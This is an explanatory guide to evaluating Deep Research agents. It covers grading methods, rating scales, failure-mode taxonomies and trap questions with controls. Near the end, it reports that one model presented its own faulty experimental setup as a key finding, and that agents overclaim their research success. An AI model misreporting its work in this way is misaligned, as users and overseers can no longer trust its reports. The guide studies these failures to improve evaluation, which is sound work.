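# How to evaluate Deep Research agents with failure scenarios and expert rating scales

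## What is a Deep Research agent, and why rate its reports with a sheet?

A Deep Research agent is an AI system that plans a search, reads many web pages over several steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. People use them for market analyses, literature reviews, legal and medical questions, and sometimes to choose a car. There is rarely a single right answer to check a report against, so it is hard to tell how good an agent is or whether a new version is better than the last. One solution is to collect the situations in which agents tend to fail, write test questions that recreate them, and ask experts to grade the resulting reports on a rating sheet, which is a form with the same kinds of questions, answer scales and instructions for every report.

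### From question to cited report

The agent is built around a language model, the kind of AI system that also runs chatbots. On its own, the model can write only from what it learned in training, so the agent's software gives it tools. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce these to three: a search tool that returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts, a fetch tool that returns the content of one page, and a command to stop. The model searches and fetches in a loop until it issues the stop command, then writes the report from the pages it has gathered. "Deep Search" agents use the same tools to find one specific fact. Yu and colleagues argue that a Deep Research agent has less difficulty finding facts than reconciling sources that disagree and organising them into a consistent whole.

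In October 2026 the presenter Mikah Sargent, in TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026), asked four products the same question about upgrading a Sacramento home to a heat pump, covering rebates, tax credits and what to ask installers. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four stages. On a request like Sargent's, they would go roughly as follows.

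1. Planning. The agent splits the request into sub-goals: which equipment suits the house, which rebates and credits apply at that address, what a careful buyer asks an installer.
2. Question developing. It turns each sub-goal into search queries, and what it has already read shapes the next ones. If a page on California rebates mentions a scheme run by the local utility, the next query can ask for that scheme's current terms.
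3. Web exploration. It runs the queries, opens the promising pages, discards the irrelevant ones and goes back for more where there are gaps.
4. Report generation. It selects the evidence worth using, combines it, arranges it under headings and attaches citations.

The stages overlap in practice, since reading often changes the plan. Some products also split the work among several agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, Anthropic's version has a lead agent that devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel, while another agent handles citations.

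Sargent timed each run, looked at the sources and compared the answers with data from official agencies. He also ran ChatGPT's ordinary web search as a control. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) gives the results.

| Product and mode | Minutes | Sources | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary web search | 2.5 | 12 | Correct on all key rebate and tax credit facts |
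| ChatGPT, deep research | 4 | 7 | Wrong on the tax credit, with misleading guidance |
| Claude | 5 | 50 | Generally correct; many sources repetitive or indirect |
| Perplexity | 6 | 17 | Precise and current; all sources official |
| Gemini | 7 | 40 | Short of current official information; one dead link |

One question isn't enough to rank four products, and the ordinary search might well lose on the next question. The table does show how many separate things Sargent had to look at. The number of sources was a poor guide to accuracy, and a reader without the agency data would have had little reason to doubt the wrong tax credit.

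### The products in late 2026

OpenAI released its agent in February 2025, and *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave a running time of 5 to 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the current version shows the user a proposed plan, which the user can edit before the work begins. The user can also limit the search to chosen websites, interrupt the run to change its focus, and afterwards read a history of what the agent did alongside the report and its sources.

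Since April 2026, Google has offered developers two versions of its Deep Research agent, a faster one and a more exhaustive one called Deep Research Max. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates that a typical run of the faster version uses about 80 searches and costs 1 to 3 dollars, while a run of Max uses up to 160 searches and costs 3 to 7 dollars. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60. Anthropic offers its Research mode only on paid plans. Anthropic's *Using Research on Claude* describes searches that build on each other across the web and, if the user connects them, email, calendar and documents. Perplexity also has a Research mode. Chinese agents include Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists alongside the American products, and agents from Kimi and Doubao. The French developer Mistral is moving the function from its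 chat product to another product, Work. Mistral's *Deep Research* now labels the chat version a legacy feature and directs users to the replacement.

This turnover means that published scores go out of date quickly. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the main products on 100 tasks adapted from real user requests. Perplexity's agent scored highest, at 70.5%, followed by Google's at 59.0% and the better of two OpenAI versions at 52.1%. One reason for caution is that most of the researchers worked at Perplexity. Another is that about two months later Google replaced the version they tested, and the OpenAI versions dated from June 2025.

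### Why short-answer tests miss most of a report

The early evidence for these agents came largely from tests with short answers. At launch, OpenAI reported 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and an average of 67% on GAIA, a test of practical questions. One GAIA question asks which nano-compound a certain 2012 article studied, and gives enough clues to identify the article. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a question asking which material has a band gap of 0.9 eV and a given density of dislocations. The expected answer is gallium nitride, and a program can mark it.

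Such tests measure skills an agent needs, since finding an obscure article requires searching well and following a chain of clues. But Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer doesn't establish that the agent reached it soundly. The heat pump request also has no single correct answer, like "gallium nitride", to check.

Two good advisers could recommend different equipment and suggest different questions for the installer, and both could be right, so even an expert's report makes a poor answer key. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,079 Chinese financial research reports of 99 types to collect the analytical questions that recur within each type. A single report covered only about half of the questions for its type. Taking the requirements from different reports changed the agents' scores and ranking. Marking against one expert's report therefore partly measures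 how closely an agent's choices match that expert's.

Reports are also hard to check because they are long. A report of several thousand words may contain hundreds of claims, and it can give a sound recommendation on page one but get a tax credit wrong on page four. Each citation adds another claim to check, that the linked page supports the sentence, and a report may cite 40 or 50 sources. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a report can score well on overall quality while individual citations remain unverifiable. It found no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) that follows the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

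The web also changes after a test is written. Rebate schemes run out of money and tax rules expire, so an answer key from March may be wrong by October. An agent that finds the new rule would then lose a mark for a correct answer.

### Four ways to grade a report

Evaluators have four main methods for grading reports, and many evaluations combine two or more.

A binary check is a yes-or-no question about whether a report contains one specific thing. For the heat pump, one check could be whether the report gives the correct status of the federal tax credit. Zhong and colleagues used an average of 39 such checks per task, about half of them on facts. In another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, a check passes only when the required fact or inference is present, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that numbers must match explicitly. This strictness makes marking easier,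 but someone has to think of every check beforehand, and a report that half explains a trade-off gets the same mark as one that omits it. Sharma and colleagues tried adding an intermediate grade for that reason.

A graded rating measures qualities that a report can have to different degrees, such as how well it weighs conflicting evidence or how clear its reasoning is. A reviewer picks a point on a scale, usually with five or seven points, so a report can get credit for partial success. Graded ratings also depend more on the reviewer's judgement, and one reviewer may give a 3 where another gives a 4.

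In a side-by-side comparison, the reviewer reads two or more reports on the same question and picks the better one or ranks them all, which captures overall preference. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) gives win rates from an internal expert evaluation that compared Google's April 2026 agent with its predecessor. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends the method to ranking several reports at once. People often find it easier to choose between two reports than to score either one. But the winner may still be bad, and a win alone doesn't show what was wrong with the loser.

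An automatic citation check tests whether the cited pages support the claims attached to them. A program pairs each claim with its cited page, and a language model compares the two. DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark of 100 tasks, includes such a check, called FACT. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists FACT's main outputs as the accuracy of the citations and the number of effective citations per task. The number of effective citations tends to rise with the length of the report, so the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* recommends giving the length next to it. A page can also support a claim and still be a bad source for it, such as a vendor's blog cited for a tax rule.

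Most recent benchmarks favour task-specific criteria, which according to *DRBench Pro* (2026) cover comprehensiveness, factuality and citation quality. A rating sheet can include these criteria as binary checks alongside graded items, so that the expert who has just confirmed the tax credit also judges whether the advice built on it makes sense. Unlike a single overall mark, the sheet also keeps the answers separate, so a developer can see which items an agent scored badly on.

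### Items, anchors and what Likert meant by a scale

An item is one statement or question on the sheet that gets its own answer. An anchor is a written description of what a point on the answer scale means. For an item on conflicting evidence, the anchor for 1 might read "gives one figure although the cited pages differ", for 3 "mentions the conflict but adopts one figure without a reason", and for 5 "sets out the conflict and justifies the choice". Without anchors, reviewers have to decide for themselves what a 3 means.

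The best-known kind of graded item goes back to the American psychologist Rensis Likert, who published a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. Likert gave people a set of statements on one topic, some favourable to it and some unfavourable. Each statement had to express a single idea. People marked how far they agreed with each one on five points, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with "undecided" in the middle. Likert then added up each person's answers to measure their attitude.

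A Likert item, accordingly, is one statement with an answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A Likert scale is the sum or mean of several such items that aim at the same thing. Suppose a sheet has four items on the use of evidence, and a reviewer answers from 1 to 5:

| Item | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusions follow from the cited evidence. | 4 | 4 |
| Disagreements between the sources are visible in the text. | 3 | 3 |
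| Several key claims rest on weak sources. | 2 | 4 |
| A reader can tell which statements are uncertain. | 4 | 4 |

Agreement with the third statement counts against the report, so the evaluator reverses that answer by subtracting it from 6. The four answers then add up to 15, for a mean of 3.75. The mean is a score on a Likert scale, while the 4 in the first row is an answer to a single Likert item.

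*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why the difference between a single item and a scale matters. A single answer contains a good deal of random error, which tends to average out over several items. A single item also often covers only one side of a quality that has many. The paper reviews four years of work from the main conference on human-robot interaction and finds that only 3 of 110 papers both designed their Likert scales correctly and applied proper statistical tests to them. A common mistake was to call one item with five answer options a "five-item Likert scale".

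People who evaluate AI output usually use the term just as loosely. Most of their "Likert" ratings are single graded items, such as "overall quality, 1 to 5". Strictly speaking, that isn't a Likert item, because it contains no statement to agree with. A single graded item can still be useful, especially for a simple, concrete quality, but it lacks the averaging across items that made Likert's method work.

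### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same reports agree. A kitchen scale is reliable if it shows the same weight each time someone weighs the same bag of flour.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the claim that a score measures what the evaluator thinks it measures. A learner may get the same mark on a written exam about road signs every week, but that mark is weak evidence that the learner can drive. Similarly, if reviewers using a rating sheet all give higher marks to longer reports, their scores will agree but will be weak evidence of the quality of the research.

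### The procedure in order

The full evaluation has six steps, and the heat pump case can serve for all of them.

1. Collect failures. The evaluator reads reports, logs and complaints and writes down the failure modes, meaning the recurring ways in which an agent's work goes wrong. An incorrect tax credit in one report is a candidate; the evaluator then looks for the same kind of error elsewhere.
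2. Write the questions. Each one is a failure scenario, a test question (with files if it needs them) on which a known failure mode is likely to show. Here it could be a purchase that hinges on a tax rule that changed recently, while plenty of web pages still describe the old one.
3. Write the sheet. It might contain a binary check on the current rule and graded items on how well the report handles conflicting or outdated sources, with anchors.
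4. Rate. The agents answer the questions, and experts fill in one sheet per report, preferably without knowing which agent wrote it.
5. Combine. The evaluator turns the answers into scores for each agent and each failure mode, and has to decide whether good structure may make up for a wrong fact that costs the homeowner money.
6. Check. Separate reviewers rate some of the same reports to test reliability, and the evaluator compares the scores with other evidence of research quality to test validity. If a model judge, a language model that fills in the sheet in place of a person, is to take over some of the rating, its answers need the same two tests.

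## How do these agents fail, and how do evaluators find out?

Evaluators collect failures in four main ways. They watch experts use a tool, label faults in many finished reports, read the agent's step-by-step record of searches and page visits, or publish single cases that went wrong. The lists overlap considerably, but each method misses some failures. For example, users see the answer and its links but rarely know which searches led to them.

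### What experts notice while using a tool

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people who had a PhD or were working towards one, in fields from medicine to meteorology, three for a pilot and 21 for the main study. They tested answer engines, which run a search and write a short summary with citations. At the time, these summaries drew on about three sources on average. Seven people used YouChat, seven used Bing Copilot and seven used Perplexity, and everyone also used Google for comparison.

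Each session lasted 90 minutes. In the first part, participants asked technical questions from their own field, so that they could recognise a poor answer. They put each question to the answer engine and then to Google, opening the links and thinking aloud as they went. Most got through about six questions in 40 minutes. The second part dealt with public debates, and participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "Zoos should exist". The researchers then gave them questions that leaned towards or against their own view, such as "Why should zoos exist?", and checked whether the answer followed the question's slant.

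The researchers labelled the transcripts line by line and grouped the labels into 16 failure cases.

| Part of the tool | Failure cases, with the number of participants who raised each |
|---|---|
| Answer text | Too little detail (21); only one side of a debate (19); overconfident wording (16); simplistic writing without critical thought (14) |
| Citations | Cited source does not support the statement (21); selective use of a source (19); no citation for a claim (18); no explanation of why the tool chose a source (15) |
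| Sources | Too few (19); more listed than used (13); untrustworthy types of source (12); several sources with the same content (12) |
| Interface | No way to select or filter sources (17); no chance to clarify the question (17); extra work to verify the answer (14); unfamiliar citation format (12) |

These numbers count the people who complained, not how often a failure happened. Someone who saw one misplaced citation in six questions counts the same as someone who saw one every time. Totals over three products can also mislead. YouChat cited every source it listed, so the 13 people who complained about unused sources were presumably among the 14 who used Copilot or Perplexity. The researchers measured rates separately by running 303 queries from the study through the three engines and automatically scoring the answers on eight metrics. Made-up information and inaccurate citations were common,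 and 50 to 80% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the engine.

Expert users catch errors that other people would miss. One participant knew that a statement was true but couldn't find it in the cited source. Another admitted assuming a citation was valid without opening it. A survey of ordinary users would probably have recorded the second participant as satisfied.

The study is less useful for complaints that depend on the 2024 products, although *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) later described it as a study of deep research agents. For example, "too few sources" hardly describes an agent that cites 40 pages. The complaints about citations and one-sided answers apply better, because Deep Research agents also attach links to sentences and answer leading questions. The four interface cases concern the product rather than the report, so they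 don't belong on a sheet for rating reports.

### Labelling about 1,000 reports

Measuring how common each failure is requires labeling a large set of reports. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this at the phone maker OPPO in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* They built their benchmark, FINDER, from the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, which seven experts made longer and more demanding. One original question was how the need for closure, a dislike of ambiguity, affects people's acceptance of misinformation. The revised task requires a 6,000-word research paper with at least 30 peer-reviewed references. Experts also wrote three to five checklist items per task, 419 in total. One item for the misinformation paper is that it must assess how valid the cited studies are.

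DEFT is a list of failure modes drawn from about 1,000 reports by the main agents of the time. It was developed using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories from the material itself.

1. Five language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, acted as the first coders. For each case, a model wrote an analysis of what went wrong and then labelled the failures. It reused an existing label if one fitted and otherwise added a new one with a short description.
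2. A program looked for pairs of labels with similar meanings, and a language model merged them where appropriate. The researchers dropped labels that came up too rarely. This left 51 concepts.
3. The researchers grouped the concepts into broader failure modes over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a random sample of records, 24 in the first round and 54 in each of the other two. They then spent about five hours resolving their differences and refining the definitions. The result was 14 failure modes.
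4. The researchers sorted the 14 modes under reasoning, retrieval and generation. They also labelled 36 records from two agents that had played no part in building the list, and found no new mode.

The experts reviewed only a small fraction of the material, so the list depends heavily on what the five models found. A failure that all five missed could be added only if it appeared in an expert's sample. The models also started from concepts taken from earlier work on agent failures, which may have biased them towards familiar problems.

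Generation accounted for 39% of the recorded failures, retrieval for 33% and reasoning for 28%. The most common failure mode was unsupported content, such as invented data or references, at 19%. Gathering too little outside information was second, at 16%. Shallow analysis, the wrong style or format, and misunderstanding the request each made up about 11%, and failure to verify information about 9%. These six modes cover roughly three quarters of the failures.

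The 19% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how many reports contained invented material. Converting FINDER's scores to error counts gives a better idea of frequency. An agent that makes E errors of one kind over 100 tasks scores 100 × cos(90° × E/100). OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 43.99 on generation, which works out at 71 generation errors, and Kimi K2 scored 20.28, or 87 errors. The plain count would have been easier to interpret, because the cosine distorts the differences between agents. The first 20 errors lower the score by about 5 points and the last 20 by about 31.

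The failure modes also overlap. In one case, Perplexity's agent had to review two decades of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from bibliographic databases. It couldn't access the databases, but it kept to its original plan of 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use this as their example of rigid planning, but it is just as good an example of unsupported content. If coders classified such cases differently, the modes' shares would change.

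The final agreement figures also don't show how consistently people would apply the list. Four experts labelled output from two agents, and the researchers compared their labels with those of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The averages were high, at 0.82 and 0.85, which is decent evidence that the model can apply the categories much as the experts do. But two experts working separately might still choose different labels for the same report.

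DEFT's name for the largest failure mode, "strategic content fabrication", also assumes an intent that coders can't observe. DEFT defines it as producing plausible but unfounded material to create a false impression of credibility. A coder can establish that a reference doesn't exist, but can't tell from the report whether the agent was trying to seem credible. A model that has learned from many academic papers may produce an academic-looking reference because one usually appears at that point in the text. "Unsupported content" would describe what the coder found without implying intent.

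### What the finished report hides

Some failures are not clear from the agent's answer. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes two from early 2025, both on questions with a known correct answer. The first question asked for the original source of a claim on the news site SecurityWeek that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. SecurityWeek had credited the figure to CyberSeek, a website with an interactive map. OpenAI's agent failed to read the map, gave up and named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent kept going and traced the figure to job postings data from the company Lightcast.

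For the second question, the agents had to find total excess deaths per million people in the United Kingdom by the end of 2023. Perplexity's agent erred by repeating essentially the same search six times, although the answer was in a structured dataset at Our World in Data. OpenAI's agent also struggled with this question.

The records point to different causes for the wrong source and the wrong figure, though a reviewer with only the final reports could reasonably blame both on careless reading. An instruction to try harder might have helped OpenAI's agent with the map, but it could easily have led Perplexity's agent to repeat a search it had already run six times.

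An advantage of these case reports is that the correct answers are known, so the agents certainly failed. But the reports are a selective sample, because people tend to publish striking cases. FutureSearch reports more broadly that agents did well on easy tasks and "spun out" on hard ones, repeating actions that didn't work. Two worked cases make that plausible, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

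Yu and colleagues examine the same kind of evidence more systematically, sorting the errors in agents' step-by-step records into two groups, system-level and task-level. They describe agents as highly prone to error in these steps. An early mistake can cause later ones. If an agent can't open the page with the current tax rule, it may use an older page, and every recommendation after that may rest on the wrong rule. A reviewer would then see several bad recommendations, all caused by one failed page visit that appears in the record.

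DEFT gives limited evidence of such chains. Gathering too little information tended to occur together with unsupported content, and misunderstanding the request with the wrong kind of output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues interpret these correlations as pathways from one failure to the next. They may well be right, but hard tasks could also produce the same correlations across reports by causing both failures. The order of events in the record is better evidence of whether one failure led to another.

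A single run can include up to 160 searches, so reading the records of hundreds of runs by hand is impractical. An evaluator with a limited budget could collect candidate failures from users and published cases, count them in a sample of reports, and open the record only where the cause matters for the test. The cause matters a great deal when a search fails. For a missing citation, the report is usually enough.

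### Which failures persist in late 2026

The 2025 shares are out of date because newer systems have overtaken the agents DEFT covers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and o3 Deep Research. The most useful recent evidence comes from tests of general models on research work, but it is indirect because those tests don't use the Deep Research products themselves.

The research institute Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The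 models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the facts and citations might well have missed this error, because the number was accurate and came from a real experiment. To catch it, someone had to ask whether the setup could have caused the result.

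*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that models may be unreliable graders of research.

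Agents also still exaggerate their success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper.

The evidence on plain factual errors is less clear. Mollick (2026) had early access to Fable 5.2 and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). That is one experienced user's view of one model, and Sargent's heat pump comparison, only a few weeks earlier, still turned up a wrong tax credit and a dead link. Both could be accurate, since a Deep Research product may run on a different model and also depends on the pages it finds.

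Evaluators should probably keep the checks on facts and citations, even if the best models now pass more of them. The late-2026 evidence suggests that more of the test should cover failures of judgement, such as settling for a first attempt or overlooking a flaw in one's own method. Evaluators can also stop testing for some older failures. Epoch dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

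### Failure modes and the signs a reviewer can look for

The table combines the failures above and replaces their original labels with plain names. The last column lists what a reviewer needs to identify each failure. "Record only" marks failures that a reviewer may suspect from the report and its sources but can't confirm from them.

| Failure mode | Sign in the report | What the reviewer needs |
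|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | The user wanted a ranking of research groups, and the report explains how to make one without naming a group | Report |
| Partial coverage | Whole parts of the request are missing, such as manufacturing and control in an engineering design | Report |
| Shallow analysis | A method appears by name, with no inputs, workings or explanation | Report |
| Missing citation | A key figure or claim has no link | Report |
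| Outdated evidence | Most sources are older than the period in the request | Report |
| Unused sources | The source list contains pages that the text never cites | Report |
| Contradiction | Two sections give different figures for the same quantity | Report |
| Padding | The same point returns in new words and adds nothing | Report |
| Wrong style or format | The length, language or layout ignores the request | Report |
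| Unsupported content | Data, methods or references that the reviewer can't trace to any real source | Report and sources |
| Citation that doesn't support the claim | The linked page exists but doesn't contain the statement | Report and sources |
| One-sided answer | The report argues one side, although the cited pages give both | Report and sources |
| Weak or duplicate sources | A scientific claim rests on a social media post, or several citations lead to the same text | Report and sources |
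| Overconfidence | Firm wording where the cited evidence is thin or disputed | Report and sources |
| Own mistake presented as a finding | A surprising result that failed runs or missing data could also explain | Report if it describes the method, otherwise the record |
| Giving up too soon | A wrong or secondary source in place of the original | Record only |
| Repeating a failing search | A gap or wrong figure where a public dataset has the answer | Record only |
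| Keeping to a plan that can't work | Every planned chapter is there, but some have no real evidence behind them | Record only |
| Skipping verification | Often none, especially if the unchecked fact happens to be right | Record only |

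## How is a known failure turned into a test question?

Most requests won't trigger a given failure. For example, an agent that merges conflicting figures into one and states it confidently will look fine when its sources agree. The evaluator therefore has to find the condition that triggers the failure, write a question that includes that condition, and decide beforehand what a good and a bad report would look like.

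### Six steps, worked on two rebate pages

To use the heat pump case again with invented figures, suppose the state energy office's website lists a $3,000 rebate for a certain heat pump, while the local utility, which pays the rebate, lists $2,000.

1. State the failure. "Handles conflicting sources badly" is too vague to test. A usable version is that the report gives one rebate figure although official pages give two, and doesn't mention the difference.
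2. Find the trigger. Here it is two pages that an agent is likely to find and that really contradict each other. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) count clearly different numbers, contradictory facts and opposing conclusions as conflicts. They exclude cases where one source is just more detailed or adds compatible information. If the $2,000 is the utility's share of a $3,000 total, the pages agree and the question tests nothing.
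3. Write a natural request that contains the trigger. For example: "I'm replacing the gas furnace in my Sacramento house this winter. What will a heat pump cost me after rebates, and what should I ask installers?" Asking whether the official pages disagree would do part of the agent's work for it.
4. Describe a good report. It gives both figures and their publishers, explains why the utility's figure is the safer one to plan with, and tells the homeowner to confirm it before signing. The evaluator should save dated copies of both pages, because either may change. In *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), the reference answers also record whether independent sources agree, diverge or come down to a single source.
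5. Name the visible sign of failure. Here it is a single rebate figure with no caveat. The evaluator should settle borderline cases before reading any reports, such as one that gives $3,000 and adds that "rebates vary".
6. Write a matched control, which is the same request without the trigger. It could name a nearby city where both pages list the same amount. A good report on that city simply states the amount.

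Each failure needs several questions that use the same trigger in different fields. An agent may miss one page by chance, so several questions give a better estimate of how often it fails. They also make it harder for a developer to fix one case without fixing the underlying failure.

### Why the control matters

Suppose agent A warns of conflicting sources in 18 of 20 trap questions (90%) and in 15 of 20 controls, where the sources agree (75%). Agent B gives the same warning in 12 of the trap questions (60%) and one of the controls (5%). Subtracting the false alarm rate leaves A with a difference of 15 percentage points and B with 55. A's higher score on the trap questions comes mostly from warning regardless of what it has read.

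In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built controls into a set of 1,188 questions by matching unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar wording and length. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which has a false premise, is paired with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Both kinds of question were needed to see the full effect of search, which across nine models raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate at which models rightly withheld an answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

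A fix for one failure can also cause another. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking for false premises makes answers to ordinary questions worse. In one setup, a model first checks whether a question contains a false assumption and, if it finds one, is then instructed to explain the mistake. If it wrongly flags a sound question, the user gets a correction instead of an answer.

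### DeepTRACE: 16 complaints, eight measures

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built *DeepTRACE* from 16 failure cases that experts had raised about answer engines. It consists of 303 questions and eight automatic measures. Of the questions, 168 are debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public issues, and the study's participants supplied the other 135 from their own fields.

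Only the debate questions have a trigger for failure built into their wording. For example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" can lead the agent to argue one side. An expert question such as "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?" is a realistic request that the agent may or may not handle well.

A language model splits each answer into statements and marks which ones address the question. On debate questions, it also sorts the statements into for, against and neutral, and rates the confidence of the wording from 1 to 5. It then compares every statement with the full text of every listed source. This produces two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. The researchers left out the links that didn't open, about 15% of the total.

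Their small example is an answer with seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 1 if a debate answer lacks statements for or statements against, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident answer | 1 if the answer is one-sided and its confidence is 5 out of 5, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 6/7 |
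| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites ÷ listed sources | 0/5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that support every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 4/7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations ÷ all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it | 4/10 |

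(The paper's formula for uncited sources puts the cited ones on top, but its example counts the uncited ones, as here.)

The answer contains seven citations. Statement 1 cites source 1, statements 2 and 4 cite source 2, and statement 5 cites source 5. These four citations are correct. Statement 3 cites sources 1 and 3, and statement 6 cites source 4, but none of these sources supports the statement it is cited for. Citation accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%. The error in statement 3 is more serious because no listed source supports it, while statement 6 is supported by another listed source and the agent only linked the wrong page.

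Thoroughness is 4/10 because the agent cited four of the ten supporting pairs in the grid. An answer that cited one correct source for each of the five supported statements would satisfy most readers, but it would score only 5/10 for thoroughness, even with an accuracy of 5/5.

#### The overconfidence rule

An answer counts as overconfident only if it is both one-sided and rated 5 out of 5 for confidence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues combined the two conditions because it's hard to say how much confidence any given question deserves. Under this rule, a one-sided answer rated 4 passes, and so does a very confident answer with a single opposing statement. Copilot's Think Deeper mode, for example, gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of the debate questions, but none counted as overconfident. The measure also excludes the expert questions, so a firmly worded error about medicine never counts.

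#### Is source necessity a vertex cover?

Source necessity is meant to show how many of the listed sources an answer needs. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues draw a line between each statement and every source that supports it, and describe the task as finding a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of points (statements or sources) that touches every line.

The paper's example doesn't fit this definition. It gives sources 1, 2 and 3 as a cover, but source 4 also supports statement 1, and the set doesn't cover the line between them because it contains neither. A cover made only of sources would have to include every source that supports at least one statement. The set {1, 2, 3} does meet a different requirement, that each supported statement has at least one chosen source. This is the set cover problem, and it matches the measure's purpose.

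Set cover and vertex cover can give different answers. Suppose sources A and B each support the same two statements. Either source is enough, so the smallest set cover has one source and necessity is 1/2. The graph linking sources to statements has four lines, and the smallest vertex cover that touches them all has two points, either both sources or both statements. Counting the sources in that vertex cover gives a necessity of 2/2 or 0/2 instead of the correct 1/2.

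The paper names the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which is fast but solves the matching problem behind vertex cover, not set cover. No known method solves set cover quickly in every case, though standard optimisation software should handle the few dozen sources in a typical report. If the researchers computed their figures as described, the source necessity results are unreliable.

#### What the conversion left out

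All 21 participants in the main study complained about too little detail, but DeepTRACE has no measure for it. For the complaint about simplistic writing, it measures the share of relevant statements, which detects filler sentences but not shallow thinking. For distrust of the types of source used, it measures citation thoroughness, which counts a vendor's blog the same as a government page. These complaints are hard for a program to measure, but an expert could score each of them on a rating sheet.

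#### Results from August 2025

The results date from 27 August 2025. The table shows the five products' research modes, in percent.

| Measure | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
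| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

The one-sidedness result is the most convincing. An answer needs only one opposing statement to pass, and GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half of its debate answers included no opposing statement. For example, it argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it shouldn't be.

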